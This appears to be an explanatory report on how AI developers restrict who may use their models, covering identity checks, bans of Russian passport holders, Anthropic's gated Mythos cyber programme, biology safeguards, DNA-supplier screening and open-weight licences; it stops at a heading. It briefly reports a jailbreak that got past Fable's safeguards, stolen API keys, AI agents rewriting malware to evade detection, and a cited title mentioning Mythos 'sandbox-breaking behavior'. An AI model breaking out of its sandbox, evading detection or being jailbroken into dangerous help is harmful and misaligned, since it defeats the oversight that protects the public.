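Ownership checks are meant to catch companies that are honest about their name but not about who controls them. Anthropic needs these checks to enforce its rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions. A registration number is a useful start, but many public registers list a company's directors and not its ultimate owners. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November restrictions on Russian-controlled organisations also cover Claude on cloud services, where Anthropic depends partly on what the cloud provider knows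 about its customers.

Sanctions screening is the easiest layer to automate, since the provider only has to compare a name with a list. It is also the narrowest, because most scammers have never appeared on any government's list. It can also flag the wrong person when a name is common. Asking customers for their purpose is useful even though a criminal can lie, because the provider can compare the answer with the account's later behaviour. If a company that registered as a translation agency starts probing hospital networks, the provider has grounds to ask questions before it is certain that anything illegal has happened.

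The dating-app studio was apparently a real business with staff, and the consultant in Mali was working for a government. Both could probably have passed an identity check, so the other safeguards depend on monitoring.

None of the first four layers would have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used API keys stolen from genuine customers. Resellers leave a similar gap unless they check their own customers. Proposals to make cloud hosts check their customers have the same problem when those customers resell what they buy.

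The last layer, review and exit, tends to get less attention than the others. Companies change owners, sanctions lists grow, and people who pass a check may sell their accounts within months. Banks therefore repeat their checks, more often for riskier customers. Some Claude users have gone through a second review, though Anthropic has not said how it chooses them.

### What the same checks have achieved in finance

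Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran the best-known test of these rules in *Global Shell Games* (report 2012, book 2014). A shell company does no business of its own, which makes it useful for hiding who owns money. International standards expect the firms that set up such companies to identify the real owner, usually from certified copies of identity documents. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to buy a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They varied the details of the emails at random to see which ones changed the replies.

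In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens complied with the international rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms were no more likely to ask for documents when the supposed customer mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them. They were much less likely to ask when the customer offered extra money to avoid the rules.

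The experiment measured what firms asked for by email, and some might have demanded more before completing a sale. Still, the results suggest that the existence of a rule is a poor guide to whether salespeople apply it to paying customers. Firms that sell shell companies are more like AI resellers than like Anthropic or OpenAI, because a reseller earns money from each customer it accepts, and somebody else suffers if that customer is a criminal. Researchers could test AI resellers in a similar way at little expense.

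Estimates of the whole system's results are even worse. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol argued in 2020, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, that the policy intercepts less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover. These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much money criminals make, but even if the true figure were ten times the UN's best estimate, 98% would still get through.

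Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. A check that deterred every criminal would lead to no seizures, because criminals would stop bringing their money to the bank. Those who carry cash across borders or pay a professional launderer lose time and money, and some may decide that the crime isn't worth committing. Bank records also help detectives long after a payment has gone through. The argument is fair and has some support on a smaller scale, since cheque fraud in Sweden fell sharply after new identification procedures. But the same argument can be used to defend a policy that does nothing, because the crimes it supposedly prevents leave no trace.

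Anthropic could measure the effect of identity checks better than the banks. It could take a group of equally suspicious accounts, randomly choose which holders must show a passport, keep monitoring all the accounts, and compare how much abuse follows with and without the check. This would show whether the check changed the amount of abuse on Claude, but not what people did after they left.

Identity checks probably deter criminals less in AI than in banking. A drug dealer with a million pounds in cash eventually needs a bank, or somebody who has access to one. A scammer who does not want to show Anthropic a passport can use a model from a developer that does not ask for one, or write the messages himself. However, an AI developer that serves its own model should find it easier than a bank to notice a bad customer, because it can read what customers type, while a bank usually sees little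 more than an amount and a recipient.

### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Malicious customers are rare, which makes screening difficult even when the check is accurate. Suppose a provider has a million customers and one in 10,000 is malicious. If its screening catches 90% of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 malicious customers and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

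| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged customers, or about 0.9%, are malicious. The provider could still truthfully describe the system as 99% accurate. For half of the flagged customers to be malicious, the provider would have to cut the share of innocent customers it flags from 1% to about 0.009%.

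Banning every flagged customer at once would cut off 9,999 legitimate ones, most of whom would lose only a few minutes if the provider looked more closely first. Suppose a second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag 81 of the 90 malicious customers and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate ones, so nearly half of the customers flagged twice would be malicious. But 19 of the original 100 malicious customers would escape, up from 10 with the first check alone.

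A passport check is usually a poor second test for a customer who has already been flagged. Nearly every legitimate customer with a passport will pass, but so will a scammer who uses his own. The check works well only if the first flag concerned identity, for example because one person seemed to be running dozens of accounts. If the flag concerned what the customer was doing, a reviewer will learn more from reading the relevant conversations than from checking a passport.

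The harm formula gives a rough measure of how much the false positives matter. Suppose each malicious customer would do 100 units of harm, and refusing him averts 16.8 of them, as in the earlier example with a good substitute. Banning the 90 would then avert 1,512 units. The policy would do more harm than good if the 9,999 innocent people banned with them lost more than about 0.15 units each, on average. With the poorer substitute, where each refusal averted 43.8 units, the limit would be about 0.39. A provider can justify many mistaken bans if it is trying to stop a mass poisoning, but not if the typical offender is posting spam.

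### Complaints from Russian passport holders

In October 2026, some Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used a paid account for work and personal projects. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Anthropic blocked him without explanation two days after charging him for his subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported the same experience.

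A user in Georgia published what he said was Anthropic's reply. It stated that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not specify the violations. Another user appealed without success, though he could still download his old conversations.

Anthropic's published rules exclude places, companies and those companies' employees, but do not mention citizenship. The company had not commented when Meduza published its article. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans. The bans may have other causes. If Anthropic mainly checks accounts it has already flagged, it will ban some of them whatever passport the user holds. A Russian in Georgia might work remotely for a company registered in Russia, which Anthropic's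 rules forbid. Some users may have connected from Russia through software that hides their location.

The timing and similarity of the complaints still make it likely that the passport played some part. Meduza reports that the bans affected people living outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, which would fit a system that treats a passport as evidence of where somebody lives. A passport is weak evidence of that, since many Russians moved to Georgia and Armenia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some because they opposed it.

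Holders of Chinese passports have had mixed results, which suggests that Anthropic does not apply a blanket ban by nationality. EconoTimes describes one user who passed a check on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others passed and kept using Claude. Some people asked for a second document could not correct their choice of document type, or found that the support pages kept returning them to the same pages. These reports don't show how common such problems are, because people who pass a check without trouble seldom post about it.

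In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which handled much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. The bank was worried about money laundering across the sector, and refusing the whole category was cheaper than examining each company. An AI provider that finds it hard to establish where a customer lives or works may similarly be tempted to go by the customer's passport instead. That could exclude ordinary emigrants without stopping a foreign intelligence service, which can probably find somebody with a different passport.

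### Privacy, missing documents and customers who leave

Identity checks create a new record that can link a person's name to their requests. Forrester counts OpenAI's ability to match a dangerous request to a real person as a benefit, and it is one for police investigations. But the same record can link a name to questions about an illness, a divorce or the person's government. People may ask fewer such questions if they have to show a passport first, even if nobody ever reads them.

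Checking faces creates a further problem, because people can't change their faces after a data breach as they would a password. The Next Web reported that researchers had already found Persona data on a server authorised for American government use, where about 2,500 files were accessible. It is unclear how sensitive the files were. In February 2026 the chat service Discord chose Persona to check its users' ages, then reversed the decision after users objected, partly because of Persona's ties to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it deletes images immediately after processing.

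Anthropic uses a more private method for checking age. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, another firm, Yoti, estimates the user's age from a selfie or reads it from a document, deletes the data at once and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Anthropic could not use this method unchanged for identity, because somebody has to keep at least some record of who a banned person was to recognise them if they come back. But the age check shows that a provider can collect less data when it has less to verify. A check that only has to establish whether a customer is a real person, for example, would not need a permanent copy of their passport.

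The law limits what companies may do with this data, but how those limits apply to Claude is uncertain. Under Illinois law, a company that collects facial geometry without proper consent can face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021. In the European Union, consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that Anthropic does not explain in its policy what happens to users who decline. If they lose their accounts, it is hard to call their consent free. Anthropic also cites other legal grounds, such as its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, so a regulator or court may have to settle the question.

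Some people cannot complete the check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID, most of them in poorer countries. Many of them also lack a computer or a good internet connection, so few are likely to be Claude customers today. Others have documents that Anthropic does not accept, including temporary paper ones and licences that exist only on a phone. Refugees whose passports have expired may be unable to renew them without approaching the government they fled.

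Other customers could complete the check but choose not to. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that some users would move to providers that do not ask for documents, or run a model on their own machines. It also questioned whether simple requests justify a check, since nobody has to identify themselves to search the web. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many customers left when asked for a document. A fall in users would not show whether the check was working, because the provider's records would not distinguish a scammer who left when asked for a passport from a privacy-conscious teacher who did the same.

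## Restricting the strongest cyber and biology capabilities to approved customers

Few customers need an AI model that can break into computer networks, so a provider can ask them for more than proof of identity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought was too good at hacking to sell to everyone. It offered the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. By November anyone could buy a version of Mythos Preview's successor, but Anthropic still limited some of the successor's abilities to approved customers.

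### One model in two forms

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is good at cybersecurity because it can understand and modify complex software. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so it is hard to remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

Anthropic instead sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos for approved customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two still share the same underlying model. When a Fable user makes a request that looks like high-risk cybersecurity or biology, the safeguards block it or pass it to a weaker model. When Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).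 Mythos answers more of these requests itself. This form of gated access combines model refusal with customer refusal, since the same request can get a different answer depending on who sends it.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic opens the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale |
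| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without using the model directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three tiers of access |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

A US government order made both models unavailable for part of June. They returned on 1 July with a new filter on Fable, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

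### What applicants have to show

Anthropic chose the first customers itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company added 150 organisations in June where a successful attack could be catastrophic and, in most cases, could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

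Since October, customers have also been able to apply through a more ordinary procedure, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The procedure covers the Mythos models and loosens the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
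| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Professional credentials or proof of a security programme | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

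A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or something similar. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Applicants also have to attest that they protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, this includes running background checks on staff and restricting outgoing network traffic. An attestation is only the customer's word, but one of the rules would limit how long a stolen API key is useful. Participants must replace their keys at least every seven days, and the ShinyHunters affiliate who stole a company's key used it for about three weeks. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

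Approval normally covers only the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. This rule should stop approved customers from reselling access, as long as Anthropic notices when somebody breaks it. The August scanning service similarly gives users only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that such a user is much less dangerous than one who can steer the model. That seems right, though the list could still help an attacker who had obtained somebody else's code.

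### Monitoring and reported breaches

By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and people review the requests that Anthropic's automated systems flag. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, cannot yet join the verification programme because Bedrock does not support this review. But some organisations are exempt from data retention and may use the programme's models for internal work without Anthropic storing anything. If one of their employees misused Mythos, Anthropic would have little to examine afterwards.

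There is some evidence that people have bypassed these restrictions. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on a news aggregator, states in a headline that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos. This is weak evidence because the page does not identify them or describe what they did. There is better evidence that Fable's safeguards failed in June. Poireault reports that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that the new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anybody who knew the technique in early June could presumably get some of Mythos's capabilities without applying for access.

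### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI's slightly older programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that the programme expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the higher tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

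OpenAI may ask applicants about their security expertise and the work they want to do. As at Anthropic, customers may use the access for internal security work, not for products they sell to others. OpenAI rejects some applicants, and its reasons can be hard to discover. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic's programme had accepted them instantly, but OpenAI's kept rejecting their personal application even though the identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could do nothing. If the account is accurate, OpenAI wrongly rejected a legitimate applicant, though one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

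In April, OpenAI gave thousands of individuals access to a modified version of a model already on sale, while Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a model nobody else could buy. OpenAI's approach helps more defenders but gives malicious applicants more chances to be approved. Anthropic has since moved closer to that approach by letting individuals apply for Defense Access, with a decision expected in two days.

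### What approved defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

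Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security researchers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives a total of 97 patches, including those for less serious flaws.

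Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic's answer on the missing details is reasonable, since researchers by convention wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw because attackers could use the description. On performance, Anthropic cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

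If other models on general sale were as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, attackers already had a substitute and the gate prevented very little harm. Anthropic's own figures offer some evidence that they were, since companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But carrying out a complicated attack is different from finding and fixing ordinary flaws, and the Institute's result suggests that Mythos Preview was better at such attacks.

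Finding the flaws was also a benefit of giving defenders access, not of refusing other customers. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everybody in April, Mozilla could have found the same 271 flaws, and thousands of organisations outside the programme could have searched their own code. The benefit of refusing everyone else was that it stopped attackers from starting on the same day as defenders.

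### How long the head start lasts

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Whether that time is enough depends on how quickly attackers catch up and defenders can patch.

Suppose Mythos reveals 100 flaws on its first day and defenders patch them at a steady pace. If attackers get a similar model after six months and patching them all takes four months, every flaw is closed in time. If patching takes twelve months, 50 flaws are still open when attackers get their model, so the restriction has done half as much good. Without the restriction, attackers would have access from the first day, when all 100 flaws were open. If patching takes longer than the defenders' head start, the share of flaws closed in time is the head start divided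 by the patching time.

On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which is about 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview appeared. The shortest plausible head start is two months, the time between Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, because anyone who could get past Fable 5's safeguards did not need to wait for a rival's model.

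Patching times vary even more. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Its figures for open-source software imply a far longer wait. If the checked sample is typical, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 in the month and a half since the April launch, or about 50 a month. At that pace, patching them all would take six and a half years.

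| Head start | Patching takes 4 months | Patching takes 12 months | Patching takes 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50 of 100 closed | 17 of 100 closed | 3 of 100 closed |
| 6 months | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| 8 months | 100 | 67 | 10 |
| 14 months | 100 | 100 | 18 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Many maintainers were still early in the 90-day period, Anthropic may have missed some patches, and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. But even at ten times the pace, the work would take nearly eight months, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. A patch also protects nobody until users install it. The gate therefore seems to have helped organisations like Mozilla, which fix their own code quickly, much more than it helped volunteers. Money and staff to write patches could help volunteers more than a longer gate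 would. Anthropic has moved in that direction, first donating $4 million and then creating a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security.

By autumn, Anthropic had a model on general sale that outperformed its earlier restricted ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, the model on general sale, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, released to approved customers in September, scored 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but this is only roughly comparable because each company's models faced different tasks. An attacker who could disable Opus 5.5's safeguards would apparently have a better tool than the one Anthropic had reserved for approved customers a few weeks earlier. Restricting Mythos is therefore of limited use unless the safeguards on other models work.

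### Why low misuse of Mythos is weak evidence

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic found only one case involving Fable or Mythos, which was a case of distillation. This is evidence against the fear that criminals would quickly get into the programme, but it does not show how much misuse the access restrictions prevented.

For most of the period this report covers, very few people could use these models. Mythos had about 50 customers in April and at most about 200 in June. On the earlier assumption that one customer in 10,000 is malicious, 200 customers chosen at random would have a 2% chance of including even one malicious customer, so Anthropic could have expected no cases even if it had selected customers that way. Fable had many more users, but it was on general sale for only about two months before the period ended, and its safeguards gave hackers a reason to use something else.

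One hacking group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, instead used Claude models other than Mythos against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until they no longer did. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Mythos might have made these attacks worse, in which case restricting it prevented some harm. But the group was evidently able to carry out serious espionage with other models that Anthropic supplied.

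Rejected applicants can keep using Anthropic's general models, so the company could check whether they later break its rules there more often than approved customers do. A higher rate would suggest that the screening rejects the right people, but it would not show what the malicious ones would have done with Mythos.

### Fable's filters and a delay in training

For customers without approval, the restriction depends on Fable's filters, which can also block legitimate work. The filters in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and the company considered them as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If that is right, fewer legitimate users will need to apply for Mythos.

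Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive revealed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that AI developers have to slow down enough to steer safely, and proposes laws on risk assessment and testing. A training delay postpones a new model but does not restrict who may use it. It gives defenders more time to patch before the model is released, but only if no rival releases an equally capable one first.

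### Biology and the trial with 153 novices

Fable's safeguards also cover biology because of fears that a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus or toxin. In August Anthropic announced that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in biology and chemistry had to use Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on the Life Sciences Verification Program, which would let life scientists use Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September, but by November organisations could apply. In its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI had announced a similar scheme for vetted customers working in areas such as biodefence.

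The case for these restrictions depends on uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do dangerous work. The most direct evidence is a trial that found little uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

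The null result is informative, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

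If the trial's result for novices is correct, restricting access to mid-2025 models would have prevented very little harm by novices, because they would have failed in the laboratory with or without a model. It would still have inconvenienced legitimate biologists. But the models Anthropic now restricts are more than a year newer, and the result may not apply to them. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and might gain more from a model's advice on design. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein design test. Skill at protein design is useful for making medicines and could be useful for harm, but the test doesn't measure what a person could achieve in a laboratory. The current restrictions on biology are therefore based more on the size of the possible disaster than on any measured uplift.

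### How DNA suppliers screen their customers

Firms that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for longer. In 2006 James Randerson, a journalist at The Guardian, ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a London address. Several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to check both the DNA sequence and the customer. Checking the sequence is equivalent to model refusal.

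Later tests have shown that the checks are uneven. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, tried to buy disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That study tested only the check on sequences, not how well suppliers vet their customers.

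Because 36 of the 38 DNA suppliers were willing to sell, refusals by the other two protected almost nobody. AI developers are in a stronger position for now, because very few companies have models as good at hacking as Mythos, and a customer refused by all of them has to use a weaker model. Developers also see a customer's work as it continues, whereas a DNA supplier sees one order at a time. But if Anthropic is right that many companies will soon have such models, the market will become more like the one for DNA, where a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier.

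### Who gets left out

Axios describes AI companies as "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders have the best tools. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had no access. Most of the named launch partners were very large American companies. A hospital in a poor country, or in one with bad relations with the United States, may need protection more than Apple does but is far less likely to get access.

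Anthropic can reply that large suppliers also protect other people. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the hospital gets the repair too. With only 50 places, it made sense to start with software that billions of people use. This argument is strong for widely used products but weak for software that only a few organisations run, because no Glasswing partner will fix it for them. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and as of June it had chosen about 200.

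It also replies that access has widened. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, customers of some security products can benefit from Mythos without applying themselves, and credits help projects that cannot pay. These changes address much of the complaint about size, but they give less help to organisations outside allied countries, especially in regions where Anthropic sells nothing. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders protested when defenders lost access in June, arguing that a Chinese model was filling the gap.

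*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set the criteria for each level of access. That would remove the suspicion that a company favours its own partners, and a rejected applicant could cite a public rule. It might not help foreign defenders, because a national institute answers to its government, which has its own reasons for preferring allies.

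## Open-weight models, whose users no developer can refuse

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos because the model runs only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and rarely learns who has downloaded them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) adds that users can also remove the model's safeguards, and that the developer loses these means of control permanently.

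Many developers attach a licence that forbids some uses. A developer can revoke the licence of someone who breaks its terms, but that person's copy of the model will still work. To enforce the ban, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and sue in a court that the user will obey. In the formula, e is close to zero for anyone willing to ignore the licence, so the ban prevents almost no harm from them, even if they have no good substitute for the model.

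### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers linked to China's army had used one anyway. Six researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained a version of Llama 2 on 100,000 military dialogues. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 in work on airborne electronic warfare.

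Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That was true, but Meta had no way to stop the army's researchers from using the model. Joelle Pineau, a Meta research executive, doubted that ChatBIT could do much, because 100,000 records are a "drop in the ocean" beside the data used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta had already done the expensive training and the researchers only had to adapt the trained model. Still, Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the paper did not say whether anybody had put it into service. The case is good evidence that the licence failed to keep the army's researchers away from Llama, but weak evidence that their use of it did harm.

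Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and wrote that one of them was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations. Meta can hardly have arranged these partnerships in three days, so the report probably did not prompt the decision.

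Until then, the ban may have constrained the American military more than the Chinese one. Lockheed Martin had good reason to wait for Meta's permission because it has to worry about American courts and its reputation, while the Academy of Military Science had no such reason. Meta can probably enforce a different term, which requires any service with more than 700 million users to ask for a licence, because the few companies that large are easy to find.

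Some newer open-weight models have licences that don't restrict how they are used. The research group Epoch AI classes two leading Chinese models released in early 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, as unrestricted. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, as summarised in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an open-source licence cannot restrict use in any field, so a model whose licence forbids military use does not count as open source.

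### Why sexual deepfakes come from a few models

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people, usually made without their consent. They provide better evidence than ChatBIT because many of the people who make them share models and advice in public. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few company decisions largely determined which tools these people use.

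In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, which people could use only through OpenAI. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked some prompts and suspended suspicious users. The researchers know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for sexual deepfakes of individuals. That August Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, with a licence and a filter to block sexual images. Users could easily turn the filter off, and models derived from this version became the main tools for making such images.

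In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator trained on data filtered to remove adult content. Researchers later counted the adapted models on Civitai, a site where people share image generators, and found 37,075 sexual models based on version 1 but only 186 based on version 2. They found 19,015 based on the third generation, SDXL, whose technical report did not mention filtering.

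This is the paper's best evidence, but the raw numbers make filtering look more effective than it was. The paper's ratio of sexual to ordinary models implies that people built about 76,000 ordinary models on version 1 and only about 930 on version 2. Version 2 was therefore unpopular for every purpose, perhaps partly because of the filtering. Relative to ordinary use, sexual use fell by about 60%. People who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1, which Stability AI could not withdraw. Filtering evidently made version 2 a poor substitute, but this does not show that anyone made fewer deepfakes.

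The researchers compared ten popular families of open-weight video models by counting search results on Reddit, Civitai and an archive site. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86% of the results in sexual Reddit forums and 40% in general ones. Licences seem to have made little difference, since Stable Video Diffusion was one of the five families whose licences prohibited non-consensual sexual images.

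Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosting platforms the bottlenecks in this supply chain, because only a few companies train the models and only a few sites distribute them, while many people adapt them and many more use them. A developer can filter its training data or test a model behind its own interface before releasing the weights, and a platform can remove models made for abuse.

The study is limited because it counts search results rather than victims, covers only English-language sites, and assumes that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for non-consensual content. The researchers also could not directly test how safeguards affect harm, because developers disclose so little about their safeguards. Keeping a model closed is not enough to prevent such harm. After the main study, users of xAI's Grok, a closed model, produced as many as 7,751 sexualised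 images in an hour. xAI had the means to refuse those users but at first used those means too little.

### After Civitai banned models of real people

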